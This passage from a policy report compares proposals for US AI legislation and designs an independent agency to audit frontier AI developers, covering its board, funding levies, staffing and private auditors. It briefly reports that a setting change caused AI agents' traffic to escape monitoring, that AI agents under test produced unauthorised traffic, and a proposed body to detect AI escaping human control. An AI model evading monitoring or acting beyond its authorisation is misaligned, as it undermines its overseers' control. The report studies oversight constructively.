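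The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The bill also relies on the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

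*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies several differences between Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves instead of needing a licence, and the department could never set standards for them. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Neither Hashim nor Bot Mutiny mentions a new agency head, a fixed term or a budget in the draft.

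Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim also said the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

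Anthropic said the draft expressed policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised a revision (see also Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The court requirement deserves more sympathy than its critics gave it. Hashim attributes it to Anthropic's experience as a target of a "capricious" administration, and a regulator under a politician's control can threaten a company for reasons unrelated to safety. But the record of DPAs suggests making the decision-maker independent instead, which deals with political misuse and preserves the power to act quickly. Sending every case to court first slows the decision-maker without making it independent. The FRONTIER Act's sequence of a short suspension followed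 by a judge's involvement would suit an independent agency well, but it is riskier under a cabinet secretary.

### Amodei's November plan

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

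The plan differs from the October draft on state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval passages in which Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm.

The five principles do not cover the design of the regulator, which should be treated as almost a sixth. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei suggested that the government be able to block training or releases. If the president could appoint the person with that power and dismiss them at will, developers would have a strong incentive to court the president, and the public would have little reason to trust a decision that a model was safe.

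### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture. He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that harm start-ups. The term usually means that an existing regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Sacks was describing an earlier stage, in which a company helps write the law to suit itself.

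The content of the proposals partly answers the accusation of capture. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire a verifier applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets only a handful of companies. Most of it would not apply to a start-up. Amodei's waiting period would likewise fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including his own, and a company that wanted the law to protect it would be unlikely to ask to keep its liability. In September, Amodei had mentioned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic already faced accusations of capture for advocating regulation.

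VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called on the same day for strict limits. This makes it less likely that the plan is a trick to help Anthropic against its main rivals, but the leading companies could all still gain from rules that slow down those behind them. Support for limits in general also doesn't mean support for Amodei's own proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that they had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

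Critics who want stricter regulation also distrust a law that developers design. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He added in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the state can impose serious penalties, and that voluntary monitoring lacks this backing. Amodei's November call for legislation addresses much of the objection about penalties but not the one about self-policing.

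Sacks wants less regulation and Karpf wants more, but both reasonably fear that the companies will end up in charge. Who drafted a bill is weak evidence of whether they will. The rules on who appoints, dismisses and funds the regulator are better evidence, and the American proposals offer least on these. The FRONTIER Act requires private verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry but sets no such condition for the Under Secretary who licenses them. General federal ethics law would limit the Under Secretary's shareholdings in companies whose cases they decide, but it would not stop the Secretary from appointing a developer's former lobbyist to the post.

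### The bodies compared

| Body | Who can give it orders | Who appoints and removes the head | Who funds it | Who hires the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | The Commission, but no national government | The Commission; no fixed term | EU budget, through the Commission | The Commission |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Depends on national law; DPA-level protection for certain police, border, justice and election uses | National law; Article 70 sets no term | The state, which must report on resources | National law |
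| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers | Government; no statutory term | Departmental budget, about £66 million a year in 2025 | Civil service |
| US CAISI | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department; no statutory term | Commerce budget; up to $10 million in 2024 | Commerce Department |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Governor; the elected attorney general enforces separately | Governor, with state Senate approval of the appointment | State budget | The office, under state rules |
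| New York's AI office | Head of the Department of Financial Services; the elected attorney general enforces separately | Governor appoints the department's head, with state Senate consent | Charges on large developers | The department, under state rules |
| Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary; no term in the bill | No authorised funding; very limited fees | No special hiring powers |
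| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department acts; a court decides on blocking | No new head reported | No budget reported; developers may pay evaluators | Evaluators hire their own |
| Amodei's November plan | Not among its five principles | Not among its five principles | Not among its five principles | Not among its five principles |

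## Designing an agency to audit advanced AI developers

Most of what protects a data protection authority (DPA) would also protect an agency that audits advanced AI developers. But the agency would oversee a few very rich firms that the government wants to succeed, and it would have to handle secret information, scarce experts and fast-changing technology. These conditions make some lessons from DPAs more important and others much less reliable.

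### What changes from data protection

Of the lessons from data protection authorities, the one about levies applies least well to advanced AI developers. About 1.2 million organisations pay a fee to the UK's data protection regulator, so no company can put pressure on it by withholding payment. A levy on advanced AI developers might have only five payers, and each could have that leverage.

Rich payers can also fight a charge in court. Under its Digital Services Act, the EU bills the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (The Star, 2025) reports that the two companies challenged a fee of 0.05% of their annual worldwide net income. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced that the EU's General Court had annulled the decisions setting their fees but provisionally kept the effects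 of those decisions in place. The Commission had adopted its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act and got 12 months to fix this. The companies received no refund in the meantime.

The government has mixed motives because it both buys from AI developers and promotes them. This strengthens the lesson from Germany and Austria that ministries should not instruct a regulator or control its staff. A government that relies on a developer's model for defence may not want that model suspended, whatever the auditors find.

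Secrecy strengthens the case for a legal right to enter premises and question staff, because some faults are invisible from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic. METR found that changing a single software setting made the company's systems misclassify traffic from its own AI agents, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. But secrecy also weakens the protection that DPAs get from publicity. If an agency can't publish its evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a mild report means the company is safe or the agency was reluctant to criticise it.

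The shortage of experts makes it more important that the agency can set its own salaries, and makes long cooling-off periods harder to justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of the most capable models. Two of the evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 staff respectively. An agency that excluded everyone with recent industry experience might not find enough auditors.

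Rapid change in AI makes vacancies at the agency more harmful. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. At that pace, one developer would release about 12 models during a deadlock as long as the one over appointing the European Data Protection Supervisor. Rapid change also weakens the case for multi-year budget settlements, because nobody can predict how much work the agency will have in five years.

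Even a company's own staff can be slow to understand what its AI systems are doing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents being tested, but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

### One agency, step by step

The table sets out a design for a country whose constitution allows independent agencies.

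| Step | Choice | Main alternative | DPA failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Own statute with a ban on ministerial instructions | Unit of a ministry, or a contract with developers | Nigeria's Bureau had no statute, so a president could have closed it |
| Board | Nine members with single nine-year terms, one ending each year | One commissioner | The UK had to investigate the person who held all the regulator's powers |
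| Nomination | Independent panel ranks three candidates in public; parliament chooses | Government proposes one name | The European Commission shortlisted candidates to supervise it |
| Vacancies | Quorum of four; the panel's first choice takes the seat if parliament misses a deadline | Incumbent stays until there is a deal | Mexico's INAI lost its quorum |
| Removal | Listed grounds, a tribunal's finding and a two-thirds vote | President or minister decides | Nigeria's president can remove Council members "not in the interest" of the public |
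| Funding | Capped levy, fixed appropriation and a reserve | A single source | Kenya's ministry passed on money late |
| Staff pay | Agency sets specialists' salaries within its budget | Civil service pay scale | South Africa's regulator couldn't attract specialists |
| Conflicts | No shares in developers; an outside office sets recusals | Board members agree recusals among themselves | Ireland's commissioners settled the terms for a former Meta lobbyist |
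| Reporting | Agency decides what to keep secret, subject to a judge | Developer or ministry decides | Outsiders can't interpret the silence about ministries in Kenya and Nigeria |

**Legal form.** Ministers can set up a testing institute quickly, but they can also change it quickly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that they shifted the mandate of the UK's AI Security Institute twice in 15 months. A contract with developers is also quick to arrange. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour starting with a contract so that supervisors can gain experience while parliament writes the law. They concede that a developer could withdraw just when the supervisor wants to stop something worth years of work.

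The statute should give the agency a range of powers, from written questions to a short suspension of a model, after which a court decides. Strong powers are not enough, because an agency may not use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They suggest that a supervisor should also record its decisions not to act, and that someone should review them. This would help outsiders tell whether the supervisor held back out of patience or fear.

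If the agency's board has nine members serving staggered nine-year terms, a government in office for four years cannot choose a majority once the system is running. But the founding government could appoint all nine members, for initial terms of one to nine years. If it stayed in office for four years, it would also fill the first four vacancies, and its appointees would keep their majority until the ninth year. The first board therefore needs a special rule, such as letting opposition parties choose four of the nine members.

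At least three members should have built or tested large AI systems, and none should work for a developer. The panel that nominates them could consist of judges, heads of other regulators and university researchers without industry funding.

With a quorum of four, a government that refused to fill any seat would need six years to stop the board from working, assuming no member left early. Giving the seat to the panel's first choice after, say, 60 days would shorten vacancies. As with Kenya's deadline rule, a majority could let the deadline pass to avoid a recorded vote, so the panel has to be trustworthy.

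A government could effectively remove a board member of this agency by withdrawing their security clearance, a power it rarely has over a data protection authority. The member would keep the title and salary but couldn't read the files. The statute should give board members access to secret material because of their office, as members of the US Congress have. A judge should quickly review any refusal to clear an employee.

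### Working out the money

Suppose the agency costs 100 million a year and five developers, A to E, pay hypothetical shares of 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 million. If A stops paying, the agency loses 40% of its income and would have to dismiss staff within months.

An 18-month reserve, in this case 150 million, would cover developer A's missing 40 million a year for three years and nine months, which is long enough for most lawsuits. If all five developers stopped paying, the reserve would last only 18 months.

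An appropriation can give the agency a minimum income, because it doesn't depend on what the developers do. The table compares a levy alone with two mixed systems. In one, the state pays half, so each developer's bill falls by half. In the other, no developer pays more than 20 million, so A, B and C pay 20 million each, D pays 10 million, E pays 5 million, and the state adds 25 million.

| Who stops paying | Levy only | State pays half | Levy capped at 20 million each |
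|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer (A) | Gap of 40 million; reserve lasts 3 years 9 months | 20 million; 7 years 6 months | 20 million; 7 years 6 months |
| A and B | 65 million; 2 years 4 months | 32.5 million; 4 years 7 months | 40 million; 3 years 9 months |
| All five developers | 100 million; 1 year 6 months | 50 million; 3 years | 75 million; 2 years |
| The government | No gap | 50 million; 3 years | 25 million; 6 years |

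A large appropriation protects the agency from developers but makes it depend on the government. The capped levy best limits the largest single contribution, which is 25 million, compared with 40 million under a levy alone and 50 million if the state pays half. If D and E still paid 10 and 5 million, the largest contribution could fall only slightly further, to 21.25 million each from A, B, C and the state.

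The cap adapts an idea from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose that no contributor should provide more than 20% of the funding for their independent body. With only five contributors, that rule would force each to pay exactly 20%, regardless of size. Their plan avoids this by also charging large investors. The cap also makes the levy less fair, because taxpayers cover 20 million of A's bill and 5 million of B's. A legislature that dislikes this could keep the full levy and put the excess into the reserve, so that the agency would not come to rely on it.

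A developer that withheld payment would hurt the agency more than one that left the country, because the agency would still have to audit it. If auditing A cost 30 million a year and A left, the agency's costs would fall to 70 million, and the gap would be 10 million even if a levy were its only funding. The law should therefore require developers to pay first and dispute the bill later, charge interest on late payments, and ban developers from selling new models while they owe money.

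Another possibility is to divide A's share among the other four developers. If the agency still cost 100 million, B's bill under a levy alone would rise from 25 to almost 42 million. B would have good reason to sue, and the agency would depend on B even more than it had on A.

The reserve has to exist before the first serious dispute. A 10% surcharge on the agency's annual cost would take 15 years to fill it, so developers should pay most of it at the start, and they can afford to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in 11 months. If the invented figures were in dollars, the reserve would equal about 0.03% of that sum.

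Independent trustees should hold the agency's reserve so that a finance minister can't take it. Meta used a similar arrangement for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still depends on the company to add money. Because a trust protects only money already paid in, the agency's funders should also have a legal duty to keep paying.

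The statute should also set the levy formula, to avoid the EU's mistake with Meta and TikTok. Spending on AI training would be a better basis than profit, because a large developer can still report a loss.

Philanthropists could also provide money. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a body, funded mainly by philanthropists with some government money, that would use public information to detect AI systems escaping human control. It estimates that the body would need about $50 million over its first two or three years. That is roughly a fifth of the invented agency's annual cost. Because donors can stop giving and some may own shares in AI companies, their money suits a small monitoring group better than an agency with legal duties.

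### Staff, conflicts and secret findings

The agency can't match the shares that AI companies give their employees, but it can offer good salaries and the chance to see inside every developer, which no single developer can offer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing evaluators may need protection from government salary caps. The same reasoning applies to an agency that does the audits itself, as long as its board sets specialists' pay within the total budget and publishes the pay bands.

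Many experts already own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Some companies' shares do not trade publicly, so a former employee may be unable to sell quickly. The agency could hire such a person immediately but keep them off that company's audits until they have sold.

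A similar compromise would help with cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question instead of leading an audit. An engineer who left A last month could explain how A stores its models, while someone else judged whether the storage was safe.

Rules for people leaving the agency need to protect trade secrets as well as independence, because an auditor who has seen inside one developer could be valuable to another. Charnock and colleagues propose cooling-off periods before evaluators join a competitor, and mention a US law that makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators may in some respects be less of a risk to secrets than a developer's own employees, who may be free to join a rival at once. If 25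 auditors left each year and each received half of a hypothetical 200,000 salary during a one-year ban, the ban would cost 2.5 million a year.

Auditors may also become too friendly with the company they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient towards firms they had inspected before. It reports more mixed evidence on compulsory rotation, because a new auditor has to learn how the firm works. A reasonable compromise is to change the lead auditor every three years and replace the rest of the team gradually.

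The field is small, and Kalkar and colleagues relay a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share social networks and ideas about which risks matter. The agency should therefore also hire people from security, aviation and medicine, who may question assumptions that both groups take for granted.

Charnock and colleagues describe ways to let auditors see secrets without taking them away. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them. An AI agency could use the same method, as long as the company being audited can't delay access or read the auditors' notes.

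Publication is harder. Charnock and colleagues accept that a voluntary agreement could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This may persuade nervous companies to take part, but a public agency that agreed to it would publish mostly favorable findings. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law on advanced AI lets developers remove trade secrets and security information from their own transparency reports if they justify the cuts and keep records. The agency should decide what to remove from its own reports, and a developer that objects should have to persuade a judge.

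The full report could go to the developer and a small parliamentary committee that includes opposition members. The public report should always state the overall result, what the auditors couldn't examine, and which version of the model they tested. The public report should expire after a major change to the model, because Brundage and colleagues warn that audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion, which removes the advantage of hiding evidence.

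### Using private auditors instead

A government could leave most of the work to independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers with its approval or under its supervision. American states have begun to try this. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. California will let verifiers apply for official recognition, but its law doesn't require developers to use them.

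In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue for a private market in regulation. A government would set the required results and license several private regulators, and each developer would have to choose and pay one. Competition would reward regulators that find cheaper and better methods, while the threat of losing their licence would stop them from lowering standards. Private firms might also pay for technical research that a legislature would not fund. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a market would regulate, though the argument doesn't depend on that.

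The plan needs enough private regulators for a government to withdraw one regulator's licence without leaving developers unsupervised. Five developers may not provide enough work to support that many. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat an auditor's independence as at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all five developers for equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need other clients to meet either limit, and three competing firms would need many more.

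Private regulators' results can also be hard to measure. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it can't wait for people to build biological weapons with the help of AI before it judges the regulators responsible for that risk. Hadfield and Clark propose that a group of experts instead judge whether private testers' methods inspire "high confidence". The government would then need many of the same scarce experts, even though relying on the market was supposed to spare it from hiring them.

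Evidence from other industries favours stopping companies from choosing or paying their own auditors. Raji and colleagues found that car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors, and that credit ratings and company accounts show similar problems. Their best evidence is a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so it doesn't show how much the payment method achieved alone. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay, with an oversight board to discipline auditors.

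Kalkar and colleagues turn this idea into a detailed system for AI:

1. A law makes companies pay an evaluation fee into a common fund in advance.
2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify for which kinds of evaluation.
3. A separately governed administrator runs the fund and invites qualified organisations to submit plans.
4. An independent committee oversees the choice among them. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it can't pick the evaluator.
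5. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result, and does not need to see the findings.
6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests and second opinions, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto them.

This removes the incentive that helped corrupt credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues also want the system to cover companies that use AI, and want those companies to contribute as the system grows. More payers would make the fund less dependent on five developers.

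The system needs several institutions that don't exist yet, and it moves the problem of independence to the oversight body and the fund's administrator. If a minister can dismiss the people who choose the evaluators, a company may be able to get a friendly evaluator by lobbying the minister. Both bodies would therefore need the protection of the same rules on appointment, removal and funding.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a much smaller independent body, with five to seven members serving three-year terms. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member. Developers and investors would pay into a pooled account, with two years of funding committed before the body published any judgement. No developer or investment fund under review could have a seat.

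The proposed body's terms protect its members well against outsiders but don't specify who appoints them. Whoever does could replace the whole board within three years. The body would judge whether developers have publicly explained who can stop a dangerous system, but it wouldn't audit the models themselves. Each explanation would need a named person, a date, a measurable number and evidence that the stop has been tested. Participation would be voluntary, and the body would dissolve after two years if nobody joined. Three of the four people proposing it disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

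A mix of public and private auditing looks best. The agency would keep the legal powers, lead each audit and sign the conclusions, but hire private specialists for work such as testing for biological risks. It would choose the specialists itself and pay them from its own budget. This would let it use scarce experts without allowing developers to pick the auditors most likely to favour them.

### Three attacks on the design

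A hostile minister acting alone would find this agency hard to weaken. Removing a member would require a tribunal and a two-thirds vote, and leaving seats empty would take six years to weaken the agency. If the minister withheld the appropriation, the reserve could replace it for six years.

The design cannot protect the agency from a parliamentary majority willing to change the law. Such a majority could add ten seats to the board and fill them at once, or abolish the agency, as Mexico abolished INAI.

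In the United States, this design would probably not survive *Trump v. Slaughter* unless the work were split between federal and state officials. A federal body would test models and publish the results, and state attorneys general, whom a president can't dismiss, would bring enforcement cases.

The agency's funding would withstand a developer's threat to leave the country. If the developer left, the agency would lose 20 million a year under the capped levy, but it would no longer have to audit the company there.

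The threat would work better on politicians, who might exempt the developer to keep its jobs and investment. The law should therefore apply to every developer that sells its models in the country, wherever it trains them. A company that earns 30% of its revenue there would be unlikely to give that up to avoid an audit, but one that earns 1% might. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could also make supervision a condition of doing business, which would still apply if the developer moved abroad.

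A small country acting alone would still fail this test. It could ban the model, but its auditors could not enter the company's offices abroad, and people might use the model anyway. Several small countries could share one agency and act as a larger market. They would then need rules to stop the country where a developer is headquartered from shielding it.

Companies can slowly weaken the agency, even without meaning to, by offering its auditors better jobs. Suppose the agency starts with 100 auditors, loses a quarter of them each year and can hire 15. It would have 90 after one year, about 77 after three and about 70 after five, and the number would eventually settle at 60. The newest employees would also make up a growing share of the team.

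If higher pay cut the annual loss to 15%, the agency could keep 100 auditors. Paying each of them an extra 100,000 would cost 10 million a year, a tenth of the budget. That might work until developers raised their offers, which they could do far more easily than the agency could obtain a higher levy. The design therefore fails this test if the pay gap keeps growing, and no rule on appointment or tenure would help. Publishing figures on departures would at least give parliament some warning before the audits became superficial.

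The agency could use AI models for more of the checking, but some of the strongest models come from the companies it audits. It could run models from several developers on the same evidence and investigate differences in their results. It would still need people who could recognise when all the models were wrong.
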